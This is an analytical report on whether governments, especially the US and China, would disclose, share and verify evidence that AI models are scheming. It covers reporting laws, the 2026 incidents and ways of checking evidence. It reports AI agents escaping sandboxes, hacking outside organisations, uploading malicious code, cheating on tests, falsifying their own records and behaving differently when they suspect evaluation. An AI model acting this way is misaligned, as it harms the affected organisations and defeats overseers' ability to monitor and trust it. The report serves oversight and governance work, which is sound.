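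The most direct objection to Soares is that he chose one failure. A commenter on his post lists cases in which governments did act: the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The commenter thinks it matters whether a threat could harm decision-makers personally, whether it strikes suddenly, and whether a response is ready. These examples show that governments can be competent, but they are weak evidence that rivals would restrain themselves. September 11 united Americans against an enemy, and the Y2K bug had a fixed date and benefited nobody. Nunn–Lugar did involve a rival's weapons, but that rival had just collapsed.

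A defender of Soares answers that Soares never claimed governments always fail. On this view, AI is harder than anything governments have handled, so they would have to do better than they ever have. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that AI differs from nuclear bombs, which did not earn their owners more and more money up to some unmarked point at which they destroyed everything. The historical cases support him here. Governments most often rejected warnings because acting on them would have meant a strategic loss, and with AI they would face a commercial loss as well.

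Others question how hard anyone tried. One commenter, who worked on British policy during the pandemic, found officials easy to influence and was disappointed that so few people tried. Another points out that campaigners normally expect a major law to take six to ten years. Later, in May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules. That is one country's policy and came five years after the pandemic began, but it gives this reply some support, because Soares had written that years of effort had achieved approximately nothing.

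*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning's effect depends mainly on what people believed beforehand, since a single event can change minds that are already prepared, and that several AI warnings have failed because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. The Chernobyl convention fits this argument even though states agreed on it quickly, because they already had an international agency, a shared way to measure radiation and decades of practice in regulating reactors. They have no agreed unit for measuring scheming.

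According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum discussion, the quality of the evidence matters most. Catching a capable model subverting its security would be warning enough if only an attempt to escape could explain its actions, while more ambiguous cases would not. The evidence from the summer of 2026 fell in between. OpenAI's agents defeated real security measures, but they did so to cheat on a test, so officials could blame bad management.

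A commenter on Soares's post suggested that a warning shot could instead persuade the leading laboratories to slow down without any change in the law. Another commenter was running a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that after the July incidents, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their slowdowns. Meanwhile, members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

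## Would the country that finds the evidence tell anyone?

A government can respond only to evidence it knows about. When a company finds that its model is scheming, it decides whether to tell its own government, which then decides whether to tell a rival government. Several laws affect the company's decision, but very few affect the government's.

### What a company has to report

The main American law on this is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth, which comes close to describing scheming, is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report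 an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The fourth kind has two large exceptions. It excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and such tests have produced most of the published evidence of scheming. It also excludes deception that does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, so a company that reaches the same abilities with less computing falls outside it.

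An official from the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to elicit hacking. The requirement to show a higher risk of catastrophe probably mattered more. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

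| Place | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| European Union | In force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
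| China | General cybersecurity rules in force | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Cyberspace authorities, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure |

New York sets a deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules but has not replaced them. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), neither of the two federal bodies best placed to collect incident reports can require them. California may forward a report to Washington but does not have to.

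None of these laws requires a government to warn another government. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and names no foreign recipient. Some reports do cross a border under the European law, because it applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. Brussels can therefore require reports that Washington can only request. But Mehta points out that the European rules largely don't cover tools a company builds only for itself, and the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

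China's rules, in force since November 2025, concern attacks and faults that damage networks or data. A model that lied to its developer without causing such damage would not clearly be covered. A separate Chinese regulation from 2021 bars people from giving undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. If a Chinese model escaped through such a flaw, as OpenAI's models did, its developer could not lawfully give an American laboratory full details of the escape until the flaw was public.

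### How one disclosure led to another

No law required the disclosures of July 2026. Hugging Face made the first on 16 July, when it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other laboratories to search too.

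Meta later disclosed an incident too, though less clearly by choice. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation, but Fortune (2026) reported that the news site The Information broke the story and Meta then confirmed it. Anthropic's search, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted, is the best evidence that one company's openness encourages others to be open. A company that discloses second also has less to lose, since it shares the embarrassment and would look worse if somebody else found the incident later.

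The chain probably would not have started without a victim that was watching its own servers. OpenAI's openness also had limits. The outside investigators agreed to examine only 18 days and not to ask whether the company had responded properly to what it knew. Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

The companies that spoke up also came under scrutiny. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack and members of Congress demanded records, while companies that had never searched their files faced neither. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the general problem, in which everyone benefits a little from preparation for failures but the burden falls on the few who slow down or invest in it. Companies also like to keep their plans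 vague, because a written promise to act on a given finding weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Staff can sometimes force disclosure, since SB 53 lets the state pass on reports from employees as well as from companies.

### Why tell a rival?

If Washington learned that an American model was scheming and told Beijing, it would reveal what the model can do and might show Chinese spies what to steal. If Washington also slowed American developers, Beijing could use the time to catch up. Chinese officials could also tell other countries that American AI is unsafe and offer them Chinese AI instead.

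If the United States found the evidence, its main reason to tell China would be that Chinese developers may be about to make the same mistake, particularly if they trained their models on the outputs of American ones. But a purely self-interested government would warn China only if the harm would spread beyond Chinese borders, because a scheming model that merely wasted a year of Chinese work would help the United States stay ahead.

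The other reason to tell is that secrets leak. Silence then looks like guilt, and the next warning is harder to believe. Some made-up numbers show how the two reasons combine. Suppose telling the rival does 3 points of harm to the government, and a disaster that starts in the rival's laboratory would do 100. If there is a 10% chance that the rival is heading for that disaster and a 50% chance that it would heed a warning, telling prevents 5 points of expected harm, so the government should speak. If the rival would heed the warning only 20% of the time, telling prevents 2 points and silence is better. But if there is also a 30% chance that the secret leaks and does 10 points of harm, telling prevents 5 points again, so the government should speak even to a sceptical rival.

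Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite a precedent for sharing useful information with a rival: American scientists shared technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear use with the Soviet Union. They suggest that Washington and Beijing share how they look for risks but withhold the specifics of what they find. This suits tests of whether a model helps people make weapons better than it suits tests for scheming, because the proposal excludes sharing a model's inner workings, which often contain the most telling evidence of scheming.

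*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes a modest exchange of methods, perhaps with a promise to make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. It traces the revival of the AI talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Disclosing a danger therefore seems to have helped bring the two governments together before the May summit.

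In the same episode, Beijing could know that the danger existed but could not examine the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

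### Broken ciphers and unreleased models

A dispute in December 2026 hinted at how Washington might handle a finding it considered sensitive. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. By then, the companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

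A government would have a weaker case for hiding evidence of scheming than for hiding a broken cipher. Anyone who learns how to break a cipher can use the knowledge against others, so warning a rival may arm it. The NSA also has its own reason to want few people to know, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A report that a model deceived its developer is much less useful as a weapon. But officials might not draw this distinction, especially if the model used a hacking technique to scheme and they wanted to keep that technique.

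In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies announced no pause. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed, said they posed no immediate threat, and restricted access to the details. A government could take a similar middle course with scheming by announcing the behaviour and the conditions that produced it while withholding how the developer built the model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This applies at least as well to scheming, since a rival that trains its models by similar methods may encounter the same behaviour independently.

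Scheming would be even harder for outsiders to find in models that companies never release, because customers and foreign researchers could not test them. The developer would be almost the only one able to find it. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests have shown some to be hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

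California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send its emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, through the confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the AI law, that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. At the August hearing, the chair of the responsible committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

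Chinese officials could read about the internal models in Axios, without any of these channels. They now know that American companies struggle to control some of their strongest systems, but they learned it from anonymous employees rather than from Washington. A government that stays silent risks having other governments find out in roughly this way.

### When the warning comes from China

Chinese researchers have also published warnings. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from America's Meta and one from China's Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves without human help. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Alibaba's in 9. The team called for international cooperation on the danger. Western news sites covered the study widely, but it had no visible effect on US federal policy. Caution about the result was reasonable,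 because the models started on a computer that already held their weights and did not have to steal them from a guarded server or find a way to pay for new machines.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk. Knight and Singer report that it found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. The laboratory's own report was less alarming. It sorted results into green, yellow and red zones, put only certain reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception and scheming, and put none in the red.

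American specialists received the work well. Knight and Singer say that it mirrors the assessments of leading American developers, and use it to argue for cooperation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented it in his newsletter as a sign that Chinese researchers worry about the same dangers. But the Shanghai results agreed with what Americans already believed, so they were an easy test of whether Americans would accept Chinese evidence. Knight and Singer also say that China lacks comparable technical means to measure catastrophic risks. A Chinese laboratory that reported something no American had seen might therefore get a less favorable reception. American officials have given more attention to their own institute's security tests of Chinese models than to the Shanghai results.

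Chinese reactions to American findings are similarly split. The September 2025 version of China's safety framework repeats many of Silicon Valley's concerns, so those concerns clearly reach China. Official media are more suspicious of Washington's motives, as their reaction to the AI talks showed.

### Does it matter who finds it first?

It matters a good deal whose model a government reports, because people judge a warning partly by what the person giving it stands to lose. If Washington announced that a Chinese model was scheming, Beijing would probably see it as an excuse for another chip rule. If Beijing said the same of an American model, Washington would probably call it propaganda. A country that reports scheming in its own model is easier to believe, since it gains little by lying. The Fudan study had some of this advantage because it implicated a model from each country, so neither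 side could easily use it against the other.

Disclosure also depends on who finds the evidence. A victim such as Hugging Face has little reason to stay silent, but it sees only the attack, not the reasoning behind it. A government institute may be quicker to speak than a company. The British one disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own a week after noticing it. Spies who found scheming in a rival's laboratory would have difficulty warning the public, because doing so could expose how they knew.

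Anyone can test an open-weight model, so foreign researchers are more likely to find evidence of scheming in an open-weight Chinese model than in a closed American one. Beijing has reason to distrust such evidence when it comes from Americans. If a model never leaves an American company, the first warning would almost certainly have to come from the company or its staff.

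## Could the other side check that the evidence is real?

If an American company found its model scheming and told the US government, which then warned China, Chinese officials could doubt the warning in three ways. They could suspect that the Americans had fabricated the evidence. They could accept the evidence as genuine but think the test was so contrived that almost any model would have misbehaved in it. Or they could accept both the evidence and the test but conclude that only that model had the problem, so Chinese developers had nothing to fix. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese warning.

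The other side could raise at least two of these doubts about the incidents of 2026. Nearly all the attacks happened with the usual safety filters off or weakened, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 seems to be an outlier on the company's own tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. It is harder to claim the evidence was fabricated, because the incidents had outside victims, but there would be no outside victims if a model deceived only its own developer.

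Verifying evidence means checking that another party's report about a model's behaviour is true and interprets that behaviour correctly. Governments could do this in at least six ways.

| Method | Is the evidence genuine? | Was the test fair? | Are other models affected? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing transcripts | Weak support | Partly answers | Does not answer | How the model reasons |
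| Sharing the test | Makes the question less important | Answers | Answers for the models that the rival tests | The test, and hints of what the model can do |
| Supervised access | Strong support | Partly answers | Does not answer | How capable the model is |
| Trusted third party | As strong as the trust in it | Mostly answers | Only if it sees several developers' models | Little, unless the third party leaks |
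| Secure hardware or cryptographic proof | Strong support | Does not answer | Does not answer | Very little |
| Small published models | Does not answer | Partly answers | Suggests an answer | A recipe for misbehaviour |

### Transcripts

A transcript contains the instructions a model received, the reasoning it wrote and the actions it took. In September Anthropic published the transcript, almost 1,900 actions long, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so anyone in Beijing can already read it.

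A language model could write a fake transcript. The Mythos 5 transcript is credible largely because of evidence outside it. The public library that hosted the package, the owners of the systems that installed it and the security firm whose database the model entered can all search their own records. A foreign investigator could check some of this evidence without Anthropic's help.

Readers can also use a transcript to test the developer's interpretation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. A Chinese laboratory could repeat this comparison with its own engineers as judges. Without access to the model, it could not repeat Anthropic's reruns from edited versions of the transcript.

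Companies guard their models' written reasoning because rivals could learn from it how to train their own models. METR gave OpenAI a private report on the Hugging Face attack with over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A transcript could also mislead even when the developer is honest, because the same investigation found that some agents had learned to falsify entries in their own records.

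### Letting the rival run the test

Washington could share the test instead of the result, and Chinese laboratories could run it on their own models. Chinese officials who saw one of those models misbehave would not have to rely on American claims. Chinese experts could also read the instructions and judge whether the test was a trap.

If both sides ran the same test, they could well find the same fault in their models, since Järviniemi and colleagues found a mismatch between models' answers and their actions at more than one company.

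A clean result from a Chinese model would be harder to interpret. The model might not have the fault, might be too weak to carry out the attack, or might have recognised the test. Beijing could easily choose the most flattering explanation and treat scheming as an American problem. Researchers in both countries publish tests, but there is no public sign that either government has given the other a test for scheming.

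### A supervised visit

Chinese experts might instead ask to run the American model themselves, at the company's offices and under its supervision. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run every model involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

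Visitors could miss real misbehaviour on a short visit. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, a visitor allowed 20 runs has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing no misbehaviour. To be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, the visitor would need about 99 runs.

Twenty clean runs should not change the visitor's mind much. A visitor who gave the American report a 50% chance of being true should lower that only to about 35%. An official who already suspected a trick might not do this calculation, so a short visit could leave Beijing more sceptical than no visit would.

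The host could make the behaviour appear sooner by restarting the model just before the point where it had misbehaved. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of the British institute's 43 runs, and at that rate 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model just before its attack on the programmer, it attacked every time, so one run would probably be enough. But the host would have chosen the starting point and supplied everything before it, which would strengthen the suspicion that the test was contrived. If the visitors wrote their own scenarios, they would again need many runs. The runs in which Claude models attacked real systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, although a company can run many copies at once.

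Visitors would also learn how capable the model was. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to the latest American models off the agenda of the AI talks, even for defensive purposes. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea of such access "politically radioactive". There is no public sign that either government has offered the other such a visit.

### An outsider both sides trust

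A third party could examine the evidence and report its conclusions without passing on the details. Commercial rivals already accept this arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and showed it non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report.

METR's work in 2026 shows how much a review's value depends on its terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps METR had pointed out. The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. If a government suspects that AI models cover for one another, a review that relies on AI readers will not fully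 reassure it.

Anthropic's arrangements with METR have varied more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on what Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But the assessment explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence.

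METR's review of the transcripts from Anthropic's four hacking incidents should come closest to what a foreign government would want. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

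A Chinese official reading the November assessment would see METR's conclusion but not the best reasons for it, because Anthropic removed evidence to keep it from competitors, who include Chinese laboratories. The official would have to trust METR, an American organisation that depends on American companies for access. In the OpenAI report, METR says that it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also says that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

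METR is easier for a suspicious foreign government to believe because it has publicly disagreed with a company it reviewed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

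A go-between for Washington and Beijing would probably need staff whom both governments accept. Some Chinese experts support the general idea. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for coordinated safety tests that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Zeng Yi leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, and the contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report doesn't represent any company's or government's position, and it doesn't name an organisation that both countries would trust to review the evidence.

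### Proofs that do not depend on trust

Cryptography could settle the narrower question of whether a particular model produced a particular piece of text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that does this. The developer first commits to a model, in effect fixing a fingerprint of its weights that it can't later change. It can then attach to each response a mathematical proof, called a zkSNARK, that the committed model produced it. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help to check whether companies were keeping to a limit on AI development.

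The method needs a lot of computing but is improving quickly. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the extra computing at 70 to 95 times what the response requires. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) had put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than ordinary use, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. If cost rises in proportion to computing, a run that costs $100 would cost roughly $7,000 to $9,500 to prove. A government could afford that for the few runs that mattered.

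Even a valid proof would show only that the model produced a response, not that the text it was responding to was true. An American agency could give the model an invented history and prove its response. The agency could also run the model 10,000 times and prove only the worst run, or commit to a model that somebody had trained to misbehave. A company could answer the last suspicion by committing to its public model well before any dispute and using the same commitment to prove the model's responses to ordinary customers. It would then be hard to claim that the company had trained a special model to produce the evidence.

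Secure hardware takes less computing than a zero-knowledge proof but gives a weaker guarantee. A chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says that this is available now, but that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious weakness between governments, because a state that wanted to cheat would own the building where the chips are kept and employ engineers who could tamper with them. Beijing would also have to trust a signature from an American chipmaker. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have used either technique to support a claim about a model's behaviour.

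### Small models that misbehave in the same way

A developer could also publish a small model that it deliberately trained to show the same fault. This would prove nothing about the original model. But if outsiders could reproduce the fault by following the same training steps, they would have reason to expect it in any model trained in a similar way, including their own.

Researchers have released misaligned models and their training data for anyone to examine, though not models that reproduce the conduct seen in 2026. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, describes models that were trained on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, and then gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Some had as few as half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models were openly malicious and did not need to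 hide anything.

Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments that rewarded cheating would be a natural starting point for demonstrating something closer to scheming in a small model. The demonstration would reveal little about Anthropic's best models, and rivals could learn from it which training environments to avoid. But anyone who wanted a misbehaving model could also learn how to make one. The larger weakness is that scheming may need abilities that small models lack, such as planning over many hours, so a rival could reasonably say that the small model was only imitating scheming.

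### Why scheming is harder to confirm than a dangerous ability

If Washington warned that a model could break into a certain kind of server, Beijing could try the attack on a server of its own. One success would confirm the warning, whatever the model's motives. To confirm scheming, however, Beijing would need to know what the model was trying to do and whether it behaved differently when it thought nobody was checking.

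In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

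A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting a case only if the model's internal activity links suspicion of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met that standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

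Foreign visitors could need far more runs to see the behaviour if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model that misbehaves in 3% of runs never does so when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of the visitors' runs. The visitors would then see misbehaviour in 0.12% of runs, and would need about 2,500 runs instead of 99 to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to grow, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have noticed the test.

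Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also measured separately whether a model tends to think about tests and whether it can tell a test from real use. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to make the data and tool responses realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. But the most realistic material is a company's own code and customer requests, which an American company would not want to show Chinese visitors.

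A rival could also dispute evidence that a model misbehaved when it suspected it was being tested, by saying that the model was playing along with a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence anyway, because they found a gap between what Mythos 5 said about the harm and what it did. That gap is a good reason not to accept a model's excuse, but it does not establish what the model was trying to achieve.

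People who agree about the events may still disagree about their cause. AISI and Anthropic investigated the same British incident separately and published on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. These two organisations work closely together and share a language and much of the data, whereas American and Chinese officials would start with less of all three.

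Intent is hard to infer even with complete access. In Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 hacking incident, the model admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers described the question as a private note. When it admitted a chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. At least some of those answers can't have been honest reports of what it believed. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. A sceptical foreign official could also point out that Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents between July and September.

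Evidence from inside the model, which researchers hope will settle such questions, is the easiest to contest. Anthropic used one tool that describes the model's internal activity in a paragraph and another that scores how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word. The company warns that the descriptions can be made up and that the second tool scores only single words. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, but it puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. Chinese scientists could not repeat the analysis without access to the model's internals, which are among American companies' most closely guarded secrets.

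### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint safety research by rival states would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side opportunities to do harm. It concludes that research on ways to verify claims about AI, and on shared protocols, may be suitable. If so, the United States and China could work together on how to check a report of scheming before either had one to send. A Chinese expert who had helped design the procedure would find it harder to call the result contrived.

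MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two governments exchange methods, with each acting on what it learns and neither demanding a concession in return. Their opening list of risks covers hacking, weapons and unreliable models but not scheming, though the governments would also discuss methods of keeping models aligned and contained.

The main objection to sharing tests is that rivals can learn from them. The evidence of 2026 came largely from hacking exercises, and a laboratory that trained its models on those exercises would make them better at hacking. Rivals could get some idea from a test of what its makers' models can do, because a developer has no need to check whether its model hides a sophisticated break-in until the model can carry one out. Chinese developers might also train their models to pass an American test without stopping them from scheming, and American developers could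 do the same with a Chinese test.

These risks are real, but they vary by test. Sharing a set of unsolved hacking problems would directly help a rival's hackers. Sharing a scenario like the British one, in which a research assistant could sabotage safety work, would teach a rival much less about hacking, though it might show how a leading laboratory organises its research. Governments could reduce the risk further by sharing how to build and score a test, including how many runs it needs, while each wrote its own scenarios and kept them secret. Neither side's developers could then train against the other's scenarios, but each government would have to trust the other's account of its results unless both tests pointed to the same fault.

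## Could the new US–China incident channel carry such a warning?

The incident channel would be the obvious way for Washington to warn Beijing now about a scheming American model. Each government gave the channel one sentence in its list of results from the September summit, and neither explained what an incident is. The White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used the same words but wrote "AI".

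In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reports. China's public summary did not mention testing before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a direct line on which each government could quickly warn the other when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. On that description, each government would use the channel to report its own country's failures, not to complain about the other's. The description sets no deadline, so a warning could come within an hour or within a month.

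EconoTimes points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what a notice would contain. The AI talks are part of the trade consultations, so by default an alert might go to a trade official. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh recall in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Bessent was talking in May about a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Officials who start from that worry may think of theft and hacking long before they think of a model that deceives its developer.

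Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement alone "produces a channel rather than a process". Someone has to be able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

### Competing designs

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, work on a voluntary line for sharing technical facts about urgent incidents, which officials would also use regularly between emergencies. In the institute's more ambitious plan, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers began meeting in 1998 to discuss safety at sea.

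The two plans differ over military involvement. Godek and Elmgren want subgroups for both military and civilian AI, with industry representatives as well as officials. Elmgren and Koh would keep the line in civilian agencies, because they think political shocks disrupt military contacts most easily. In one arrangement they suggest, the State Department would run the American end, backed by the government's AI testing centre, and the Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator.

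They would also let a notice reach technical staff without first passing through political officials. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) instead stresses that hotlines let leaders manage incidents quickly and at the highest level. Evidence of scheming probably needs both, since technical staff would have to judge the transcripts before leaders could decide whether to order a pause.

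The proposals differ most on what should happen after the message arrives. Elmgren and Koh want no commitments and no argument over blame, while Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to review the incident together. A joint review would be more useful for scheming, because the receiving government has to work out whether its own developers' models have the same fault. But the review would also expose more of the sender's secrets.

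China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a more gradual idea from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who would begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. For instance, US and Chinese officials could separately decide which of the summer's incidents deserved a notice, then compare their answers. This would show whether they mean the same thing by "serious" without either side revealing anything new.

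### A model that hid its actions for five weeks

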